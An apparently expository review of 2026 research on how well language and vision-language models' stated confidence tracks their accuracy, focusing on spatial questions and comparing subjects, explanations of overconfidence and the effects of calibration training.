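
In an experiment with real photographs, GPT-5-mini judged the relative sizes of 35 pairs of objects from two viewpoints. It gave contradictory answers for 30 of the pairs, each time favouring whichever object looked larger. Since the objects hadn't changed, at least one of the two answers for each of those pairs was wrong, which the experiment could establish without knowing the correct answers.

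Telling the models to check visibility and viewpoint first had mixed results. GPT-5-mini recognised 30 per cent of the unanswerable questions, up from 8 per cent, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66 to 55 per cent. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on such cases almost stopped it from relying on misleading appearances. After training, it abstained on 86 per cent of these questions and answered the other 14 per cent correctly, so it had mostly learned to recognise when a picture was unreliable rather than to work out the true sizes.

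Vision-language models seldom abstain on other subjects either, according to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), so this reluctance isn't specific to space.

### Checking the answer from outside

If a model's own confidence is a poor guide, another program may be able to judge the answer better. Imran and Lee (2026), in *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, tested this with BLIP-2 and CLIP, two old models that were right only about half the time. When a model stated that a dog was to the left of a person, a separate object detector drew a box around each of them. A small classifier then estimated whether the model was right, using four signals:

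- how well the answer agreed with the positions of the boxes
- how little the boxes overlapped
- how sure the detector was that it had found the objects
- the model's own confidence, which for BLIP-2 was the probability of the first token it generated

For BLIP-2, the three outside signals made up 87.4 per cent of the classifier's feature importance, a measure of how much it relied on each signal, and the model's own confidence made up 12.7 per cent. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.674 on 312 test questions. A method based on stated confidence and agreement between differently worded prompts scored 0.503, no better than chance.

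Removing a signal is a more useful test than feature importance, which depends on how the classifier was built. Without BLIP-2's own confidence, AUROC fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, which is well within chance variation for a test of this size. Without the agreement between the answer and the boxes, it fell to 0.503. Yet that agreement alone scored only 0.493, so the geometric check was evidently useful only together with information about when to trust it. The low score is surprising for a signal meant to check the answer. Part of the reason may be that the formula recognises only left, right, above and below, although "near" was also a possible answer.

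BLIP-2's confidence may have done badly because of how Imran and Lee measured it. They asked questions such as where the dog was relative to the person, and the first token of the reply could easily be a word like "to" or "on". Comparing the probabilities of "left" and "right" would have been a fairer test. CLIP scores each possible relation directly, and its own confidence had a larger share of the importance (20 per cent), but the classifier's AUROC was only 0.583. The study makes a reasonable case for outside checks on these two models, but we can infer little from it about the models of late 2026.

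### Error ranges that are too narrow

A model can also express doubt about a location by giving a range. In *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot has a map of a building and hears a remark such as "I left my backpack on the table". A general-purpose language model receives the remark and a written list of the objects on the map, then estimates the backpack's most likely position and how far off that estimate might be in each direction. This is the closest of these studies to a text-only test of spatial confidence.

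Naveen and colleagues scored the ranges by, in effect, dividing the error in each of the three dimensions by the stated spread, squaring the results and adding them up. If the ranges are right, each dimension contributes 1 on average, so the total averages 3. Even when the language model was working from the table the speaker meant, its total averaged 72 in one set of scenes and 172 in another. Its errors were therefore about 5 times as large as its ranges implied in the first set [√(72/3) ≈ 4.9] and nearly 8 times as large in the second.

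These averages overstate how bad a typical range was. The scores had standard deviations of about 690 and 740, so a few very large misses must account for much of the total. Widening every range by a factor of about four reduced the averages to 4.2 and 9.9. But when a remark could refer to several objects, the same kind of correction made the ranges far too wide. The model's original ranges were too narrow overall, and they also didn't distinguish well between positions it had nearly right and those it had badly wrong.

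A smaller model trained for this task scored 1.8 and 3.4, much closer to the ideal, and its position errors were less than half as large. So a model can give calibrated ranges with the same kind of description.

Naveen and colleagues then combined each model's estimate of the object's location with what the robot's camera saw. They conclude that the robot would have done better to ignore the remarks than to use the general-purpose models' estimates. This is true on their main measure, which is logarithmic and heavily penalises giving the true location almost no probability, but the estimates helped on other measures. In the 44 runs where the camera saw the object at some point, the robot's best guess was on average 2.3 metres from the object with the language model's estimates and 5.5 metres without them. Whether overconfident directions are worse than none depends on how much harm a confident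 mistake does.

### Two people with different maps

In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) measured Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in a task based on recorded conversations, in which one person describes a route to another whose map differs slightly. One map may show two parked vans and the other only one, so the speakers can agree about "the parked van" while looking at different vans. The model had to judge whether both speakers meant the same landmark, and its confidence was the probability of its "yes" or "no" token.

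With both maps, the model's average confidence was 91 per cent and it was right 74 per cent of the time. With only the conversation, the figures were 86 and 61 per cent. The maps reduced its overconfidence from 25 points to about 17, but they also made it answer "yes" more often and miss more of the misunderstandings. Written descriptions of the maps had much the same effect, so poor vision was not the cause.

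The ECE with both maps was 0.094 when the speakers meant the same landmark and 0.403 when they didn't. A well-calibrated model could produce a similar difference. The speakers meant the same landmark in 72 per cent of cases, so a model that always answered "yes" with 72 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its ECE would be 0.28 on the matching cases and 0.72 on the others. The overall gap of 17 points is better evidence of overconfidence. The task also tests whether the model can follow a conversation, so a model that understood both maps perfectly could still fail.

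### Cases where models flag uncertainty well

Some models do have useful information about what they don't know. In Theory of Space, the experiment with three connected rooms, Zhang and colleagues also showed the agents a set of points on a plan and asked which they had not yet observed. The score, called F1, is high only if an agent finds most of the unobserved points and includes few others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79 per cent with text and 70 with images, and GPT-5.2 scored 65 and 54. The agents, especially Gemini, therefore had a fair idea of where they hadn't looked, though this is different from knowing which of their answers were wrong.

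Training can also make spatial confidence more informative. In *SpatialCORE*, Sultan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that draws boxes around the relevant objects as it reasons. They measured its uncertainty from the probabilities of the digits in each box's coordinates. At first, the boxes it was more certain about tended to be less accurate (a correlation of +0.38 between uncertainty and accuracy).

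They then trained the model with a reward that gave more weight to accurate boxes when the model was certain of them. The correlation changed to −0.42. The boxes overlapped the reference boxes by an average of 77 per cent in the most certain quarter of cases and 36 per cent in the least certain quarter. Accuracy on the spatial questions rose only from 44 to 48 per cent. This confidence is about where an object is in the picture, and the model could be right about that and still get the relation between two objects wrong.

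As a counterexample, *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes an image-editing model trained to refuse requests that can't be carried out. It refused 96 per cent of the impossible maze requests. A second version, trained the same way except that stock phrases replaced the specific reasons in the example refusals, refused only 41 per cent. In the other categories the difference was much smaller (92 against 87 per cent), probably because a model has to work through a maze to find out that it has no solution, and the examples with reasons showed it how. The first version also completed 74 per cent of the feasible requests across all categories, so it was not refusing everything. However, the comparison depends on a single training run of the second version.

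## Whether confidence is equally informative in every subject

Models are often confident in wrong answers about space, but they may be just as confident in wrong answers about chemistry or law. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) compared subjects by giving 33 models the same exam questions and asking how confident they were. Confidence was more informative in some subjects than in others, but the study did not test spatial reasoning separately.

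### Exam questions from six groups of subjects

The questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Cacioli sorted its subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each. The models answered each question in a new conversation, giving a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no instruction to reason first. Cacioli measured each model's discrimination in each group by its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the averages and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the largest differences between groups.

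| Subject group | Average AUROC, 33 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.889 | 17 of 165 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 0.619 | 11 of 172 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 0.754 | 15 of 150 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 0.623 | 6 of 160 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.485 | 7 of 171 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.573 | 6 of 163 |

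Gemini's confidence was very useful in applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, but it seems to have been useless in natural science. Its overall AUROC of 0.712, which suggests moderate usefulness, doesn't show this difference.

The science result is based on only seven errors, however, because Gemini's run timed out after 981 questions. We would get a score of 0.485 if all seven wrong answers and 159 of the 164 right ones had the highest rating (½ × 159/164 ≈ 0.485). If just three of the wrong answers had been rated below every right one, the score would have been about 0.71, the same as Gemini's overall figure. Cacioli argues that the gap isn't sampling noise, because the 95 per cent intervals for science (0.47 to 0.50) and applied subjects (0.79 to 0.96) don't overlap. But those intervals come from resampling the answers Gemini gave, and resampling seven equally confident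 errors can't produce a less confident one, so the science interval is probably much too narrow.

Gemini is also the most extreme of 33 models, so chance probably exaggerated its differences between subjects. When Cacioli randomly split each model's questions into halves, the pattern of strong and weak subjects in one half barely predicted the pattern in the other (a median correlation of 0.16). Cacioli therefore advises against relying on any single model's profile. An earlier version of the study had singled out GPT-oss-120B because its confidence was close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the program that extracted the ratings had filled in a default of 50 for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers. Excluding those answers raised the model's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.80.

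The averages over all the models are much more reliable. Applied subjects came first in all 500 resamplings, while formal reasoning and natural science were each in the bottom two more than 90 per cent of the time. Applied subjects were clearly ahead of every group except factual recall, and the other groups didn't differ reliably from one another. The gap is modest. A right answer outranks a wrong one in confidence in about 75 of 100 pairs in applied subjects, compared with about 66 in formal reasoning.

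Difficulty doesn't explain this order in any simple way. The models did worst in applied subjects, where they got 83 per cent of questions right, and best in the humanities, where they got 92 per cent. Easy subjects also limit the comparison because they leave few errors to study. The median was 20 errors per model and group, which typically gave an interval about 0.2 wide. Halving that width takes about four times as many errors, or 80, and a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would need about 1,600 questions to make that many.

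The few remaining errors may also be unusual. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) points out that many benchmarks contain ambiguous or unanswerable questions. A model that answers almost everything else correctly may have good reason to be confident in an answer that doesn't match the answer key. A fair comparison between spatial questions and other subjects would therefore need equally difficult questions and many errors in each subject.

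It would also need a sensible definition of "spatial". Subjects in the same MMLU group were no more alike in how informative confidence was than subjects in different groups. Mazes, compass directions and distances between cities may differ just as much in this respect.

### Trivia and logic puzzles

Geography appears as a separate subject in a study of trivia questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gave 5,000 of them to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The measure of confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, and Cacioli calculated how much it reveals about whether the answer is right:

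share of uncertainty removed = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty (entropy) about whether an answer is right before we know the confidence, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The share, I/H, is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if knowing it removes all the uncertainty.

After a scoring error was corrected, science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models. An earlier version of the study had reported geography as the weakest for Gemma-2-9B, which might have suggested that places were a special case. But the scoring program had often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote longer sentences than others. In the corrected results, the two subjects are almost level for Gemma-2, at 0.079 for science and 0.084 for geography, and geography is the second weakest for two of the other models.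 Trivia questions about capitals and rivers require only stored facts, so these scores are weak evidence about confidence in a layout.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) compared factual recall with reasoning in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The logic questions include some spatial puzzles, but Kale doesn't report results for them separately. The table shows how informative the models' confidence was when they rated their answers after giving them. ECE is the calibration error, so lower is better.

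| Questions | GPT-5.4, ECE | GPT-5.4, AUROC | Claude, ECE | Claude, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.194 | 0.606 | 0.077 | 0.703 |
| Mathematics | 0.315 | 0.751 | 0.108 | 0.791 |
| Logic | 0.286 | 0.690 | 0.472 | 0.695 |

Both models had larger calibration errors in logic than in trivia. But GPT-5.4's confidence separated right from wrong answers better in logic, and the other model's did so about equally well in both subjects. A user would have to correct the logic ratings more, but they would be no less informative.

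The set-up may have caused part of the calibration error. Kale limited each output to 450 tokens, which is short for a worked solution to a hard puzzle. If the limit cut off some solutions, it would have lowered accuracy in logic without affecting trivia.

Unfamiliar facts hurt calibration as much as a change of subject did. Kale had native speakers write 201 questions in Marathi, an Indian language, about local events. When the models rated their chances of being right before answering, GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.42, compared with 0.20 for English trivia, and Claude's was 0.38, compared with 0.07. Translating the ordinary trivia into Marathi raised ECE by at most 0.05, so language was not the main problem, though Kale notes that the two sets of questions differ in other ways. Models might likewise be overconfident about the direction between two obscure villages because the places are unfamiliar,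 even if they have no special difficulty with space.

### Four explanations for confident spatial errors

There are at least four plausible reasons why a model might be sure of a wrong direction, and more than one could be true.

Models may be overconfident on spatial questions only because those questions are hard. If confidence changes less than accuracy from one question to the next, models will be overconfident on hard questions in any subject. They should then be no more overconfident on spatial questions than on other questions they get right equally often, and they should be underconfident on easy spatial questions.

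Confidence may instead depend on how fluently the model produces an answer, or on how often it would give the same answer if asked again. If so, a mistake the model makes every time should get high confidence, while one that varies between attempts should get low confidence.

A model might also check single steps without checking whether they fit together. Since models mostly store relations from a short prompt as separate links, their confidence could apply to the links and not to the layout. As an illustration, suppose that a route has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. The chance that the whole route is right is

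0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the model reports its confidence in a typical step, it will give 95 per cent for a route that it gets right only 60 per cent of the time. It overstates its accuracy by 35 points, even though its confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. The gap would be zero for a single step and 59 points for twenty. The rating also wouldn't help distinguish right routes from wrong ones, because every route would get 95 per cent. In practice, a model that loses its position may get several steps wrong in a row, which concentrates the mistakes in fewer routes and makes the gap smaller.

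The remaining possibility is that training seldom corrects spatial mistakes. Developers can easily check a mathematical answer or run code, but they may never notice a wrong direction given in a conversation. If this is the cause, feedback on spatial questions should make a model's confidence in its spatial answers more accurate, and feedback on other subjects should help much less.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

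*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* contains a good test of the effect of difficulty. Eleven models had to predict the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die, and state how likely the prediction was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could make the task harder by narrowing this range, without changing the kind of question. Official life tables give the real probabilities.

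With a range of one year, the models' average confidence was 34 per cent and the real probability was 10 per cent. With a range of 20 years, the figures were 81 and 92 per cent, so the models had gone from overconfident to underconfident. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people, and it arises whenever confidence is only loosely related to accuracy.

The study also included logic puzzles from a law school admission test. In one, eight students have to fit into a timetable of six reports under several conditions. These puzzles resemble spatial problems because one arrangement has to satisfy every condition at once. The table shows six of the eleven models.

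| Model | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% |
| o3 | 97% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% |

Four of the eleven models solved nearly all the puzzles, and none of them was overconfident by more than 5 points. The other seven, which solved fewer, were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. All eleven answered the same 86 puzzles, so the type of puzzle can't be the whole cause. We should expect overconfidence to shrink on any spatial task that newer models master, since a model that gets 99 per cent right can be overconfident by at most one point on average.

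Difficulty explains why confidence is too high on average, but not why it fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. In Cacioli's comparison of exam subjects, the models did worst on the applied questions, yet their confidence was most informative there.

Moran and Whiting's experiments help explain what models base their confidence on. They took questions from six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and asked 20 models whether they could answer each one before they tried. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to seem before they said no. When one model said yes and another said no, the one that said yes was only slightly more likely to do better, and no more likely if the two models were similarly accurate. A model's confidence therefore predicted another model's errors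 about as well as it predicted the model's own.

Moran and Whiting also asked the same model about each question 20 times. The average judgement of all the models still predicted that model's success at least as well as its own repeated judgements did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 using the average across all models and 0.62 using its own judgements.

Mathematics seemed to be an exception, because differences in confidence did predict which model would succeed. Moran and Whiting examined the responses and found that the reasoning models were solving the problem first and then reporting whether they had succeeded. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, but a user would want it from a model that has to plan a route.

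If models judge difficulty mainly from how a question looks, they should be most overconfident on questions that look easier than they are. A question about which way someone is facing after six turns may be one example, since it is short and uses only common words. Moran and Whiting didn't include a spatial benchmark, but the idea is easy to test. If it is right, different models should be overconfident on the same spatial questions.

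### Mistakes that a model makes every time

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, predictions from a linear probe on the models' activations had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

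The predictions did not always follow accuracy, though. On unfamiliar topics they mostly followed how strongly the model favoured one option over the others, which the researchers measured as

consistency = 1 − H(answer) / log(number of options)

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97 per cent and each of the others 1 per cent. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether that option is right or wrong. Its chance of giving the right answer is 97 per cent in one case and 1 per cent in the other. If confidence follows consistency, the model will be equally sure both times.

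Yax and colleagues found this error. When Qwen3.5-9B answered medical questions on topics outside its training set, its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and they were far too high on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Across all the datasets, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more the prediction followed consistency.

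This is the best evidence for the agreement explanation, although it comes from small models that answered without written reasoning.

Fluency alone is a less convincing explanation. Cacioli calls the token probabilities in the trivia study a fluency measure because they depend on how natural the wording is as well as on whether the answer is right. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence also reflects information not in those probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear formula can extract well-calibrated information about accuracy from a model's activations, and that this information lies along a direction almost unrelated to the one that controls stated confidence. A model may therefore contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the number it gives the user.

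*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small set of components that raise a model's stated confidence whether or not its answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably. Such a bias would make a model overconfident in every subject, not only about space.

### Steps and whole routes

None of these studies asked models to rate routes of different lengths, so the evidence on the step explanation is indirect. The explanation could account for the rise in Claude's ECE in logic, from 0.34 before it solved the puzzles to 0.47 afterwards. A written solution with plausible steps might look more convincing than it should. But GPT-5.4's ECE on the same puzzles fell from 0.48 to 0.29, and the limit on output length makes both changes hard to interpret.

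Kale also had annotators sort 200 wrong answers by cause. Confidence was lowest in answers that failed because of faulty reasoning. It was highest in answers that contained invented facts, at 84 per cent before answering and 76 per cent afterwards. This counts against the simplest version of the step explanation, because if models regularly checked the steps and overlooked the whole, we would expect high confidence in answers with faulty reasoning. However, the sample covers all the subjects together, so it may hide a different pattern in spatial puzzles.

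A better test would compare ten-step routes with single-step spatial questions that the model also gets right 60 per cent of the time. If difficulty alone causes overconfidence, the model should be equally overconfident about both. If the model reports its confidence in a single step when asked about a whole route, it should be much more overconfident about the routes. The experimenter could also ask how confident the model is in each step and check whether its confidence in the whole route is closer to the average of those ratings or to their product.

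### What confidence training carries over

Training can make confidence much more accurate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after such training, a model gave low confidence for most of the answers it still got wrong, with no loss of accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. We also need to know how far these improvements extend to new subjects to judge whether accurate confidence on spatial questions requires feedback on spatial questions.

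Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common answer appeared. They then found how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. For example, if answers with 80 per cent agreement were right only half the time, the model would learn to say about 50 per cent. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on three sets of questions together.

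| Test questions | In training? | AUROC, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert multiple choice | Yes | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| School mathematics | Yes | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| Trivia | Yes | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions | No | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| Medicine | No | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| Law | No | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

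(All the test questions were new, including those from the sets used in training.)

The improvements in new subjects were much smaller, and calibration on common misconceptions got worse. In another version of the experiment, Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to state the level of agreement without converting it to accuracy. Discrimination was about the same, but ECE was 0.27 higher on average. Agreement is therefore enough to rank answers by how likely they are to be right, but turning that ranking into accurate percentages requires feedback about which answers were correct. If a model's answers about directions agree with one another more often than they are right, percentages learned from trivia will be too high for directions.

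The training didn't carry over between ways of expressing confidence either. Learning to rate single answers did not help the models choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, or vice versa. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), still lists whether such skills are general or task-specific as an open question.

These results fit the idea that models lack feedback on spatial mistakes. So does the earlier finding by Naveen and colleagues that a small model trained to locate objects from remarks gave much more realistic error ranges than general-purpose models. But training could help under nearly any explanation. A more specific prediction of the feedback idea is that training on trivia or mathematics would leave a model overconfident about space, and neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Yax and colleagues tested that.

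A model that gets better at spatial tasks won't necessarily become less confident when it is wrong. Cacioli's exam data show two kinds of progress between model generations. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83 per cent of the mistakes that Gemma 3 27B had made with high confidence, but its average confidence on the questions it newly got wrong was still 91 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35 per cent of Opus 4.1's confident mistakes, but its confidence in those it repeated fell from 89 to 81 per cent. A model that improved at mazes as Gemma did would make fewer mistakes but be just as confident in the ones it still made.

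### Is a confident error evidence against a map?

A confident wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks a map, because the model may have a map that is wrong. A model that answers from one wrong layout should repeat the same mistake, and its confidence will be high if it depends on how often its answers agree. A model that calculates each answer afresh should give more varied answers, with less confidence. Confidence in a repeated error could therefore be slight evidence of a stable layout, although a fixed bias, such as always judging the object that looks larger in a picture to be the larger one, would have the same effect.

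People are also overconfident on hard questions. The research on this isn't specifically about space, but a local who confidently gives a visitor wrong directions can still have a mental map of the town.

Confident answers that contradict each other are more informative. A model might say in one conversation that the library is north of the station and in another that it is south, with 95 per cent confidence each time. At least one of those ratings is badly wrong, and no single layout fits both answers. The contradiction would be evidence against a consistent map at any level of confidence.
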